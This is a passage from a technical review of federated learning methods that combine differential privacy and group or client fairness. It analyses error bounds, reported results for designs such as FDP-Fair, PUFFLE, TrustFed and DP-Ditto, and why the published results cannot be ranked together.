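| Private fairness | (SN²ε²)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |

The number of features is d. The smoothness β describes how gradually a person's chance changes with their features, and a larger β makes it easier to learn from similar people. A larger margin γ means fewer people lie close to the decision threshold. With γ = 1, the share of people within a small distance of the threshold is proportional to that distance.

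With two features, β = 1 and γ = 1, the bound becomes

1/√(SN) + 1/(SN²ε²)^(1/3) + 1/(SN) + 1/(SN²ε²)

Five clients with 2,000 records each have 10,000 records in total, so the classification term is 0.01. Any method that learns from examples has this kind of error, even without privacy or fairness requirements. If FDP-Fair averages over neighbourhoods that cover 1% of the possible feature values, each contains about 100 people, and the estimated chance is typically wrong by about 0.1. This changes the decision only for people whose chance is within about 0.1 of the threshold, roughly a tenth of the population. Each changed decision raises the chance of misclassifying that person by at most about 0.1, so the overall error rate rises by at most about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

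The private classification term measures how much the noise affects those estimates. It is about 0.004 at ε = 1 and 0.017 at ε = 0.1. The noise needed to hide one record in an average shrinks as a client gathers more records, which is why N appears squared in this term.

The fairness terms are much smaller, at 0.0001 without privacy. They come from estimating τ, a single number that depends on everybody's data. With 10,000 records, the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.01, which affects about 1% of people, with a loss of about 0.01 each. The noise added for privacy contributes only 0.00000005 at ε = 1 and 0.000005 at ε = 0.1.

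Both fairness terms vanish if the most accurate classifier already keeps the gap under the cap, because τ is then zero. They also vanish if the gap can be closed by changing decisions only for people whose chance is exactly 50%, since approving them is as accurate as rejecting them.

### More records per client, or more clients

The error that privacy adds can differ greatly for the same total amount of data, depending on how many clients the data is split among. The table uses the same assumptions as before and leaves out the fairness terms, which are at most 0.0005 in these cases. The figures ignore constants, so they are useful for comparing cases but do not predict actual error rates.

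| Clients × records each | Classification | Private classification, ε = 1 | Private classification, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| 500 × 20 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.079 |
| 5 × 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 50,000 × 20 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

Splitting 10,000 records among 500 clients instead of five raises the private classification term at ε = 1 from 0.004 to 0.017. Keeping five clients and lowering ε to 0.1 raises it by the same amount. In general, spreading a fixed amount of data over 100 times as many clients has the same effect on the bound as dividing ε by ten, because each client adds its own noise.

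The size of the trade-off also depends on whether existing clients collect more records or new clients join. If the five clients each collect 100 times as many records, the privacy term shrinks faster than the classification term, and at ε = 1 it falls from about a third of the classification term to about a sixth. If new clients with 20 records each join instead, both terms shrink, but the privacy term shrinks more slowly, going from 1.7 to 3.7 times the classification term. A few hospitals can therefore lose less accuracy to record-level privacy by collecting more patients' records, while in a network of phones that grows only by adding phones, privacy accounts for more and more of the remaining error.

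Under these assumptions, privacy causes the larger loss when ε falls below (S/N)^(1/4). This threshold is about 0.22 for five clients with 2,000 records each and about 2.2 for 500 clients with 20 each.

Adding features has a larger effect than either. With ten features instead of two, the classification and private classification terms for the five clients are both about 0.22 at ε = 1, so the bound gives little information about accuracy. The bound is weak because it assumes only that similar people have similar chances. Methods that assume a simpler relationship, such as logistic regression, need far less data if that assumption is right.

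Splitting data among clients reduces the accuracy that any algorithm can guarantee, not only FDP-Fair. Auddy, Cai and Chakraborty (2024) prove this for classification without a fairness cap in *Minimax And Adaptive Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification under Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints*. Their upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when each client must protect its own records. FDP-Fair's classification and private classification terms agree with these bounds. They also find that, for equal clients with identically distributed data, no classifier can reliably beat a random guess below an ε of roughly 1/(√S · N). This threshold is about 0.0002 for the five clients and 0.002 for the 500.

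Models with a fixed number of parameters show the same effect. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, study how accurately clients can estimate d parameters from n records in total, split evenly among m clients. Privacy is at record level, and a number μ sets its strength. (At μ = 1, telling whether a record was used is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves one standard deviation apart.) Ignoring logarithms, the smallest achievable mean squared error is about

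d/n + m · d²/(n²μ²)

The privacy term grows in proportion to the number of clients. With ten parameters, 10,000 records in total and μ = 1, the first term is 0.001. The privacy term is 0.000005 with five clients, 0.0005 with 500, and 0.01 if every record belongs to a different client. The privacy term becomes the larger of the two at about 1,000 clients, when each client has ten records, the same as the number of parameters.

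Splitting the data among more clients can also reduce accuracy when no privacy noise is added. In the same analysis, clients that train fully on their own data and average their models only once have an additional error of up to about m²d²/n². This is 0.000025 with five clients and 0.25 with 500, even though all the data come from the same distribution. A client with 20 records fits ten parameters badly, and averaging cannot remove errors that are in the same direction at every client. A method called FedHybrid starts from this average and then has clients send gradients over several more rounds, which brings the error close to the minimum for any number of clients. Some of the error that privacy appears to cause when clients are small may therefore come from too little communication.

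The lower bounds assume that each client's message is private on its own. If clients instead used secure aggregation and each added only a share of the noise, the private classification term for 500 clients with 20 records each could in principle fall from 0.017 to about 0.002 at ε = 1. FDP-Fair doesn't use secure aggregation, but its clients send sums, which they could combine this way if they rounded them to a grid.

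### What the cap costs

The small fairness terms in the bound cover only the error from estimating the thresholds. Enforcing the cap can itself lower accuracy, as it did for the two banks with different customers. The bound doesn't include this loss, and more data cannot recover it.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, separate the permanent loss of accuracy caused by a fairness cap from the loss caused by estimating the threshold from limited data. They study data held in one place, without privacy protection. On the Adult income data, their method reached 80.8% accuracy with demographic disparity capped at 14 percentage points, 80.3% with a cap of 8 points and 79.1% with a cap of zero. Tightening the cap from 14 points to zero therefore lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, 170 times the 0.01 points that the formula gives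 for estimating the threshold from 10,000 records. The formula ignores constants, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the permanent loss is clearly the larger one here.

Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the estimation error, so the non-private fairness term in FDP-Fair's bound is unavoidable in the worst case. That term exceeds the ordinary classification term only when γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β), meaning very few people lie near the threshold. Most decisions are then easy, but the threshold is hard to locate because moving it hardly changes the fairness gap.

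Under the usual assumptions, the private fairness term is never the main effect of privacy. It would exceed the private classification term only if γ were greater than 1 + d/β, but the lower-bound proofs assume that γ is at most d/β. In this model, privacy mainly makes it harder to predict people's outcomes, and the noise in the fairness step has little effect.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for data held in one place. Its method, DP2DP, trains a private classifier and then corrects the classifier's decisions using a second dataset of n people. The correction needs only their features and group, because demographic parity doesn't depend on true outcomes. A lender could use applicants whose loans are still running. The gap between groups approaches its target at a rate of log(n)/√n, compared with 1/√n for the best non-private methods. With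 10,000 people, the extra log(n) factor is about nine, though constants could make the real difference larger or smaller.

FDP-Fair's weakest guarantee is for α, the cap on the gap. The bound allows the true gap to exceed α by an amount that depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates people's chances. For five clients with 2,000 records each, two features and β = γ = 1, this excess is of the order of 0.1, or ten percentage points, ignoring constants. For CDP-Fair with the same 10,000 records at ε = 1, the excess is about 0.01, nearly all of it from the finite sample, with only 0.0001 from the noise.

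The extra error is so much smaller because going slightly over the cap changes few decisions, and those are close ones. But a guarantee that allows fifteen points would not reassure a regulator who sets a cap of five. Designers can leave room for the overshoot by aiming for a lower cap, as long as α is larger than the overshoot. With a strict cap and little data, they can't do this.

### What the experiments found

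The algorithm's designers tested CDP-Fair on simulated data with two features, where 30% of people belonged to one group. The most accurate classifier was wrong 10.6% of the time and had a gap of 55.9 percentage points between the groups. With 5,000 to 9,000 records and ε between 0.75 and 4, CDP-Fair kept the average gap under every cap they tried. Loosening the cap lowered the error until the cap no longer had any effect. More records or a larger ε also lowered the error, as the theory predicts.

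FDP-Fair behaved similarly with four, five and six clients holding 2,000 records each, and its error fell as clients joined. A second experiment divided a fixed total of 7,200 records among one to five clients. With one client, FDP-Fair did about as well as CDP-Fair, and its error rose as the data was split further. For this case, the formula predicts that the private classification term is about 1.7 times as large with five clients as with one. The experiment confirms that error rises, but five clients are too few to show what happens with hundreds.

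In these simulations, the designers set the tolerance around the cap to 0.03 instead of calculating it from the theory. In a separate check, a larger tolerance led to a larger gap, which sometimes exceeded the cap but stayed within the tolerance. The overshoot was therefore smaller than the worst-case bound suggests, and the designers could control it directly.

The experiments also used two real datasets. On Adult, which covers 48,842 people, the classifier predicted income from age, type of employer and education, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On Law School, which covers 40,000 applicants, it predicted admission from features such as test scores and grades, with race as the sensitive attribute. On Adult, classifiers without a fairness step far exceeded the strict caps, while both new algorithms stayed under them. The private algorithms made more errors than a fair method without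 privacy, but the difference shrank as ε grew.

On the Law School data, privacy noise also affected the gap. The non-private method's gap stopped growing once the cap was too loose to affect it, but the private algorithms' gaps kept widening as the cap loosened, though they stayed below it. The designers suggest that under strict privacy, the approval rate can fall almost to zero in one group while staying higher in the other. Without a cap, the noise would therefore have made the classifier less fair.

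These tests are weak evidence about federated learning, because they ran FDP-Fair on the real data with only one client. The close match between FDP-Fair and CDP-Fair shows that the binary tree makes the results only slightly worse, but the tests don't measure how much worse they get when real data is divided among institutions.

### Clients whose data differ

The bound assumes that every client's records come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of real hospitals and banks. Auddy, Cai and Chakraborty relax this assumption for private classification without a fairness cap. They require the more likely outcome for each kind of person to be the same at every client, but the strength of the signal can differ. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% chance of heart disease at the hospital that will use the model, but only a 51% chance at the hospitals that supply the data. The correct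 prediction is the same in both cases, but 51% is much harder to distinguish from 50%.

If the signal weakens this way everywhere, so that the distance from 50% at the other hospitals is the square of the distance at the hospital using the model, the classification term for five clients with 2,000 records rises from 0.01 to about 0.046. The private classification term at ε = 1 rises from 0.004 to about 0.015, so the loss from privacy is still the smaller of the two. The analysis does not cover clients that need opposite answers for the same input.

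If clients differ, FDP-Fair's two thresholds could close the global fairness gap but leave large local ones. The algorithm also requires each person's group membership, both in training and when it makes a decision. Noise on those attributes would add an error that the four terms leave out.

The guarantee also protects only individual records. Protecting a whole client would require N times as much noise, and the private classification term would then depend only on ε and the number of clients, not on how many records each client held. At ε = 1, the term would be about 0.13 for 500 clients and 0.58 for five, so five hospitals could not learn a useful model this way.

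The bound does not cover client fairness. It averages the error over all clients and assumes they are identical, so it gives them all the same expected accuracy. A client with unusual data could have much lower accuracy without changing any of the four terms.

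## Algorithms designed for all three goals

Few algorithms aim for accuracy, fairness and privacy together. Those that do mostly combine existing techniques, such as a fairness penalty, clipping and noise, and sometimes a personal model for each client. Their papers tend to report a "balance" between the goals, which can mean that the algorithm dominates its rivals or only that it gives up some accuracy to gain fairness and privacy.

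### A fair teacher and a private student

One of the earliest designs keeps fairness and privacy apart. Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021), in *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, had each client train two neural networks:

1. A teacher network learns from the client's own records, with no privacy protection. Its loss is the prediction error plus λ times the gap between groups, and λ keeps rising while a gap remains. The teacher never leaves the client.
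2. A student network learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions. The client clips each record's gradient and adds noise, which is meant to give record-level privacy.
3. The client sends the student to the server, which averages all the students. Clients then continue training from the average.

The experiments used five clients for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. On the Adult income data, ordinary federated training reached 87% accuracy with a demographic-parity gap of 17 points. The fairness penalty alone gave 85% and 2.9 points. Adding privacy at ε = 10 gave similar figures. Accuracy fell as ε fell, but the gap followed no clear pattern. The combined design was more private than the two baselines, which had no privacy protection, but it did not dominate them.

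The stated ε also doesn't account for the teacher, whose predictions depend on every record the client holds. The noise hides the effect of one record's gradient, but changing that record can change the teacher, and with it the answers the student learns for all the other records. Padala and colleagues further duplicated records, especially from minority groups, to bring two datasets up to 50,000 records. By the basic rule for groups of records, someone whose record appears three times gets a guarantee of 3ε, so the people the fairness penalty is meant to help may have the weakest privacy.

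### Fairness constraints inside private training

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, brought the fairness constraint into private training itself. The work came out of an internship at Apple and protects everything a user holds. The algorithm requires each group's result on some measure, such as the false-negative rate, to stay within a tolerance α of the result for the whole population. A round works as follows:

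1. The server sends the model to a sample of users.
2. Each user computes the gradient of the loss. For each group, the user also computes the number of records, the total of the fairness measure and the gradient of that total. All of this goes into one long list of numbers, which the user clips.
3. Secure aggregation adds up the lists, and noise goes into the sum, so the server sees only a noisy total.
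4. The server estimates how far the gap exceeds α, raises a penalty in proportion, and updates the model.

If g is the excess over α, the update for a single constraint is

λ ← λ + γ · g
w ← w − η · (∇L + λ∇g + c · g∇g)

L is the average loss, and γ and η are step sizes. The last term, with strength c, pulls the model towards the region where the constraint holds. Without this term, the method did about as well on pooled data, but under privacy it left a gap of 2.3 points instead of 0.1.

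On Adult, with ε = 2, the results were unusually good.

| Training on Adult | Accuracy | Gap in false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated | 85.1% | 12.1 points |
| Private | 84.7% | 14.8 points |
| Private with constraint | 85.1% | 0.1 points |

The constrained model dominated the private baseline at the same ε. It also matched the ordinary model's accuracy while being fairer and more private. These results hold when fairness is measured by the false-negative rate, which the algorithm targeted. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, was slightly larger than in the ordinary model. The private runs also used 1,000 users per round instead of 200.

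In the second test, the researchers altered handwritten digits so that some looked like black pen, some like blue pen and some like chalk on a blackboard, and added a constraint requiring equal accuracy on all three. Private training without the constraint reached 80.7% accuracy, with a gap of 40.9 points between styles. With the constraint, the gap fell to 1.5 points, but only because the model did badly on every style. Its accuracy was 9.3%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

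With three groups, each user sends four gradients' worth of numbers, and the server estimates each group's accuracy by dividing one noisy total by another. The noise often reversed the sign of the correction, which pushed training toward a wider gap. The reported δ implies a population of about 4,000 users. When the researchers calculated the noise for a population 1,000 times larger and used 2,000 users per round, the constrained model reached 92.7% accuracy with a gap of 7.3 points, compared with 95.1% and 15.3 points without the constraint. At that scale the method narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy, and the gap still exceeded the 4-point tolerance.

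Whoever runs this method chooses the tolerance, the strength c, the step sizes, the clipping limit and the number of users per round. Training is also slower, because each user can take only one step before reporting back.

### PUFFLE and its fairness target

*PUFFLE* (Corbucci, Heikkilä et al., 2024) lets clients train for several steps between uploads. The user sets a target T for demographic disparity, which is easier to interpret than the abstract penalty weight it replaces. Demographic disparity is the difference in the rate of a given prediction between one group and everyone else, so T = 0.09 means the rates should differ by at most nine percentage points.

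Clients protect their records with their own clipping and noise. For each small batch, a client combines two gradients,

(1 − λ) · (gradient of the loss) + λ · (gradient of the disparity)

so λ = 0 means ordinary training and λ = 1 means training only for fairness. After each step, the client compares the batch's disparity with the target and adjusts λ:

Δ = T − (batch disparity + noise)
velocity ← momentum · velocity + Δ
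λ ← λ − ρ · velocity, kept between 0 and 1

Suppose T is 0.09, λ is 0.50, momentum is 0.5 and ρ is 1. Ignoring the noise, a batch with a disparity of 0.17 gives Δ = −0.08 and raises λ to 0.58. If the next batch has a disparity of 0.15, Δ is −0.06, the velocity becomes −0.10, and λ rises to 0.68. λ falls after the disparity drops below T, though momentum delays this.

Some clients can't compute a disparity because they hold data on only one sex. Each client therefore reports noisy counts of its predictions for each group, and the server sends back combined rates that these clients can use instead.

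The privacy budget has three parts:

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The first part of the privacy budget covers the model updates, the second the adjustments to λ, and the third the counts sent to the server, so any budget spent on measuring fairness is unavailable for training the model. The adjustments to λ are hard to protect because the noise is scaled for a single record changing the disparity by as much as 1. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in a single reading would be about six times the unprotected model's disparity of 0.17 on one dataset, so only the average over many steps can steer λ.

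The sum also leaves out two steps. In the published pseudocode, each client sets its starting λ by comparing its true disparity with the target, without adding noise. The researchers also chose settings by searching for the highest accuracy on validation clients whose disparity met the target.

PUFFLE was tested on 202,599 celebrity photos, 60,420 Dutch census records and 1,664,500 American census records. The task was to predict whether the person was smiling for the photos, and whether their salary was above $50,000 for the American records. Sex was the sensitive attribute in all three datasets. The photos and Dutch records were split among 150 clients, half of which lacked one sex or one combination of sex and outcome. The American data came from the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The table gives accuracy, then disparity in points, for the strictest target on each dataset.

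| Data | FedAvg | Private, no penalty | PUFFLE, λ adjusts | PUFFLE, λ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (ε = 5, target 4) | 90.8% / 17.0 | 87.4% / 15.1 | 68.3% / 4.0 | 77.5% / 4.0 |
| Dutch (ε = 0.5, target 6) | 81.0% / 24.6 | 80.9% / 23.4 | 63.3% / 4.7 | 64.4% / 5.0 |
| American (ε = 1, target 6) | 78.2% / 23.6 | 78.0% / 22.4 | 77.1% / 6.7 | 77.6% / 5.5 |

The paper's main claim is that PUFFLE cuts unfairness by up to 75% while lowering accuracy by at most 17%. Those figures come from the photos at ε = 5, and the detailed results include larger drops in accuracy. One is from 90.8% to 68.3%, a loss of 22.5 points, or 25% of the starting accuracy. Corbucci and colleagues themselves report a drop of 21% on the Dutch data, compared with 1.4% on the American data.

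Most of the accuracy loss comes from fairness rather than privacy. On the two census datasets, privacy noise alone lowered accuracy by 0.2 points or less. Meeting a disparity target of eight points on the Dutch data lowered accuracy to 62.0% even without noise. Duan and colleagues found the same pattern on the Adult data.

PUFFLE gives up accuracy for fairness at the same ε, so it doesn't dominate private training without a fairness penalty. It also doesn't reliably reach the Pareto front. With λ fixed and a target disparity of nine points on the photos, accuracy was 77.4% and disparity 10.2 points at ε = 5, but 73.3% and 10.7 points at ε = 8. Stronger privacy can't improve the best achievable model, so the search probably found poorer settings at ε = 8. Adjusting λ was no better than fixing it in the table, though it sometimes was at other targets. Its main benefit is that nobody has to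 guess what disparity a given λ will produce.

Test results often came close to the target, but PUFFLE doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data. Corbucci and colleagues also say that PUFFLE can't handle clients whose data favour different groups, or clients that want different levels of privacy or fairness.

### TrustFed and the search for a front

Each run of PUFFLE aims at one target. *TrustFed* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) instead has the server search for good trade-offs during training. Each client trains with a fairness penalty, then adds noise to its model, its fairness gap and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases). The server averages the models and builds a statistical estimate of how the learning rate and the penalty's weight affect the fairness gap and balanced accuracy. It repeatedly picks the pair of settings expected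 to most enlarge the region of dominated results, has clients try them, and updates the estimate.

Balanced accuracy matters when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the Adult data, about three-quarters of people have low incomes, so a model that predicts "low" for everyone is about 75% accurate and perfectly fair by demographic parity, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Several of the fairness methods that Badar and colleagues tested came close to this, with fairness gaps near zero and balanced accuracy between 50% and 60%.

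The table gives balanced accuracy, then the demographic-parity gap in points. The data were split at random among three clients. FairTrade is an earlier method by some of the same researchers that does not include privacy protection.

| Data | FedAvg, ε = 3 | FairTrade, no privacy | TrustFed, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 56% / 0.3 | 78% / 2.0 | 79% / 0.2 |
| Law school | 55% / 0.7 | 68% / 0.8 | 76% / 0.05 |
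| Credit default | 61% / 4.3 | 69% / 1.0 | 65% / 0.5 |
| Adult income | 50% / 0 | 75% / 0.1 | 72% / 2.2 |

On the first two datasets, TrustFed dominated FairTrade. On Adult, FairTrade was more accurate and fairer but had no privacy protection, so neither dominated. TrustFed's ordinary accuracy on Adult was 61.2%, worse than predicting low income for everyone, so the ranking depends on which accuracy measure matters to the user.

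FedAvg with noise was the only private baseline, and its ordinary accuracy on Adult was 23%. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' private baseline reached 84.7% on the same task at a lower ε, though with a different set-up. Poor tuning is a likely reason for the low figure, and beating such a weak baseline is little evidence that an algorithm performs well.

TrustFed's measurements of privacy and global fairness are also doubtful. Its noise formula covers a single release, and the paper describes no accounting across rounds. If ε = 3 applies to each upload of the model, ten rounds could use up to ε = 30 under basic composition, not counting the fairness scores that clients send during the search. The server computes "global" fairness as the weighted average of the clients' gaps, which is zero for the two banks with no local gaps but a global gap of 24 points. Gaps in opposite directions would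 also cancel.

### Private training with personal models

Another approach is to protect only what clients share, since a model trained and kept on one device reveals nothing to anyone else. Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, use joint differential privacy, which limits what all the other users can learn about a person but lets that person's own model depend freely on their data. They prove that combining local learning with a private shared model can give a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than the shared model alone.

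*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to client fairness, measured by the variance of the clients' losses. In its algorithm, DP-Ditto, each client clips and adds noise to the model it uploads, and keeps a second, personal model that it doesn't share. As in Ditto, a weight λ pulls the personal model towards the shared one. In DP-Ditto, λ ranges from 0 (training alone) to 2 (using the shared model). Noise in the shared model affects the personal one only through λ. For linear models, the researchers prove that the fairest λ falls as the noise grows. Noise also builds up over rounds, so they calculate when to stop training.

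In tests on three sets of images divided among 20 clients, DP-Ditto was more accurate than four other personalised methods with added noise, and its accuracy was more even across clients. But those methods weren't designed for noise, and the best λ for DP-Ditto was only 0.005 at ε = 10 and 0.01 at ε = 100. Since λ can go up to 2, these settings are almost the same as training alone. For two of the image sets, training alone did best in the longer runs at ε = 10, and it has perfect privacy, so clients in that position have little reason to join.

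The privacy budgets are also weak, since the δ of 0.01 used here would allow a procedure to publish a random 1% of the records. The noise formula gives each client only 1/√20 of the noise needed to protect its own upload, which is enough only if the server sees just the sum of the uploads. In this design the server sees every upload, so a stated ε of 10 is closer to 45 against the server.

*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its setting, institutions choose their own record-level privacy budgets, and stronger privacy makes them rely more on one another. The results differ because the two designs add noise in different places. DP-Ditto keeps the personal model free of noise, so noise in the shared model is a reason to rely on it less. In the 2022 paper's design, each institution's own model is noisy, and averaging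 the models removes much of the noise. A hospital that publishes its personal model, or lets outsiders query it, is in this second situation because it must add noise to that model to protect patients from those outsiders as well.

### What designs from 2026 improve

The newest work fixes particular faults in the earlier designs, such as tuning on private data. In *PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the server simulates training on a public dataset to learn which clipping limit suits each privacy budget, and clients then look up their limit. With the same record-level budgets, this raised accuracy by up to 26% over fixed limits.

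Another fault was sending too many numbers. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d, so a client that sends 1,000 numbers instead of 100,000 needs only a tenth as much total noise for the same clipping limit. *Privacy-Aligned Personalized Federated Learning with Compact Adaptation and Variable-Length Gaussian Communication* (Xu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to personal models. Each client releases a private description of its data once, then trains only a small, fixed set of coefficients. The rounding error from compressing the coefficients also serves as the privacy noise. On two image datasets, the method matched or beat private training of the full model, and at ε = 16 on colour photos it cut protected uploads by a factor of 2.67.

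PUFFLE left open how to include clients with unequal privacy budgets. The selection rule of Xu, Zhang and Huang lets them train together, but it gives clients that want more privacy less influence. The gains reported for these three designs are in accuracy or communication, so their effect on fairness is unknown. For group fairness, FDP-Fair has the strongest guarantee. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) bounds both its error and its fairness gap, but assumes that clients' data are alike. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. A round of FedPF took 410 milliseconds with both privacy and fairness, 355 with privacy alone and 320 with neither.

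### Why the published results cannot be ranked together

It is tempting to put all these results into one table and sort it by accuracy, gap and ε. The designs measure different things.

| Design | Fairness measure tested | Protected unit | ε (δ) | Private baseline | What users choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | demographic parity, equalised odds | record | up to 10 (about 10⁻⁴) | none | initial λ, noise |
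| Constrained training | false-negative rate, accuracy by group | user | 2 (5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴) | private federated training | tolerance, c, users per round |
| PUFFLE | demographic parity | record | 0.5 to 8 (3 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻³) | private training, no penalty | target, split of ε |
| TrustFed | demographic parity, equal opportunity | record | 0.1 to above 4 (not stated) | FedAvg with noise | fairness limit, length of search |
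| DP-Ditto | variance of client losses | record | mostly 10 and 100 (10⁻²) | four personalised methods | λ, number of rounds |

Three of them used the Adult data, but they can't be simply ranked because their fairness targets and measures differ. Padala and colleagues' student model had about 85% accuracy and a demographic-parity gap of about 2.9 points at ε = 10. Constrained training had 85.1% accuracy at a lower ε of 2, but its demographic-parity gap was 8.7 points because it targeted the false-negative rate, where its gap was only 0.1 points. Anyone who wants equal approval rates would prefer the student model, while anyone who wants equal treatment of qualified people may prefer constrained training. TrustFed's gap was 2.2 points, but it measures a different quantity from demographic parity, so it can't be compared with the other two.

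The same word can even refer to different calculations. Suppose a third of applicants are women, and a model approves men 12 percentage points more often than women. At a single client, TrustFed would measure a gap of 12 points. Constrained training would measure 8 points for the same model, because it compares each group with the whole population, and women are 8 points below the overall rate while men are 4 points above it.

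A user-level ε of 2 protects each record at least as well as a record-level ε of 2 with the same δ, but the record-level guarantee is far weaker for a user with many records. The size of this gap depends on how researchers split the data among users. Judging by their δ, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues appear to have split the 48,842 people in Adult among about 20,000 users, or fewer than three records each on average. Their user-level guarantee was therefore much easier to provide than it would be for phones with thousands of messages.

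Results with the same ε, unit and measure would still not be comparable if one design ran with five clients and another with thousands, or if researchers tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. To rank the methods fairly, researchers would need to test them on the same data, divided in the same way, count privacy loss by the same rules, and tune every method with equal effort.

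## Head-to-head tests of privacy and fairness methods

Wasif and colleagues have come closest to ranking the methods on equal terms. In a comparison published in October 2025, they tested eight privacy methods, several combinations of those methods and five fairness methods in the same training set-up. Their conclusion that encryption is fairer than noise is doubtful because the two protect against different threats, and the detailed results weaken it further. In those results, the rankings also change easily with the data and the measure used.

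### What they ran

The four datasets are 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, 70,000 pictures of clothing, 4,320 brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. The researchers divided each dataset among 50 clients in two ways. In the even split, all clients hold similar data. In the uneven split, some simulated hospitals have 80% Alzheimer's scans and others 80% healthy ones, the share of fraud varies from 0.5% to 10% between institutions, and clients hold different mixes of digits or clothes.

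Training lasted 20 rounds, and the results are averages of ten runs. In each round, five of the 50 clients made 40 passes over their data before uploading, so each client took part twice per run on average. If the server picked clients at random, each had a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never taking part, and about six of the 50 would contribute nothing to the model in a given run. Some of the differences between clients would therefore come from chance in who was selected.

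The privacy methods include client-side noise, server-side noise, homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and three older anonymisation techniques, such as k-anonymity, which groups updates so that each one looks like several others. The fairness methods are agnostic training, Ditto, q-FedAvg and two related to q-FedAvg, q-FedSGD and q-MAML. In q-FedSGD, clients send a gradient after every step. q-MAML trains a model that clients can adapt quickly.

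The researchers measured fairness by the variance of accuracy across clients and by the variance of loss, which they call loss disparity. They measured privacy by the success of a membership inference attack and by a leakage rate, the average change in each entry of a client's gradient when the client adds or removes one record. Lower is better on all of these measures.

### Whether encryption is steadier

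According to Wasif and colleagues, methods based on noise react most strongly to the setting q, which controls how much weight q-FedAvg gives to clients with high loss. They report that encryption keeps fairness steadier, within 5% of the baseline, at two to three times the computation. (Bendoukha and colleagues measured an overhead of only 5% for their encrypted system, so the cost depends heavily on the implementation.)

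The table gives loss disparity for the even split.

| Data | Protection | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Server adds noise | 0.0227 | 0.0490 | 0.0837 |
| Digits | Homomorphic encryption | 0.0288 | 0.0168 | 0.0048 |
| Digits | Multi-party computation | 0.0220 | 0.0165 | 0.0048 |
| Clothing | Clients add noise | 0.447 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| Clothing | Homomorphic encryption | 0.166 | 0.0050 | 0.00004 |

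On the clothing data, raising q from 0 to 10 cut loss disparity by a factor of several thousand under both encryption and server-added noise. On the digits data, raising q reduced the disparity under encryption, as intended, but increased it when the server added noise.

A possible reason is that the q-FedAvg server divides the sum of the updates by the sum of the clients' numbers hₖ, which shrink quickly as q rises if losses are below 1. For a client with a loss of 0.5, a scaled update of length 1 and L = 10, hₖ is 10 at q = 0 and about 0.03 at q = 10. If the noise in the sum stays the same size, it moves the model more than 300 times as far at q = 10. Designers could avoid this by scaling the noise to the reweighted updates.

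The other evidence that fairness is steady comes from a test in which the researchers raised an encryption parameter, the polynomial modulus degree, from about 4,000 to 16,000. Fairness hardly changed, which is expected because the parameter affects the security and overhead of the encryption and should not affect the model.

On the clothing data, moving from the even to the uneven split lowered accuracy by 0.257 under homomorphic encryption and by 0.135 when clients added noise. This does not support the claim that noise-based methods lose the most accuracy when clients' data differ. The noisy models may have lost less because they were less accurate to begin with.

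### Whether weaker privacy is fairer

Wasif and colleagues also conclude that a larger ε improves fairness but makes attacks more successful. Their figures for q-FedAvg, with clients adding the noise, support the conclusion about attacks but not the one about fairness.

| Data and split | Loss disparity, ε = 2 | Loss disparity, ε = 8 | Attack score, ε = 2 | Attack score, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
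| Digits, even | 0.0066 | 0.0126 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Clothing, even | 0.0064 | 0.0022 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Digits, uneven | 0.0146 | 0.0732 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Clothing, uneven | 0.0173 | 0.0338 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The researchers say loss disparity fell in all four cases, but it fell only on the evenly divided clothing data. It rose in the other three, growing fivefold on the unevenly divided digits. They also cite these tests when advising practitioners that noise can raise loss disparity by up to 20% when clients' data are very uneven. But in the tests, loss disparity changed by up to a factor of about six on the pictures and, with q-FedAvg, by a factor of about 90 on the brain scans. On the pictures, it was lowest where the noise was heaviest.

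A likely explanation is that heavy noise made the model about equally bad for everyone. A model that gives each of ten classes a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3 on every client, so its loss disparity is zero. Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on pooled data, where very strict privacy gave inaccurate models with small gaps. The published results for varying ε can't confirm this explanation, because they cover only measures that changed noticeably, and accuracy is not among them. Accuracy was therefore about the same at every ε, but it could have been high or low.

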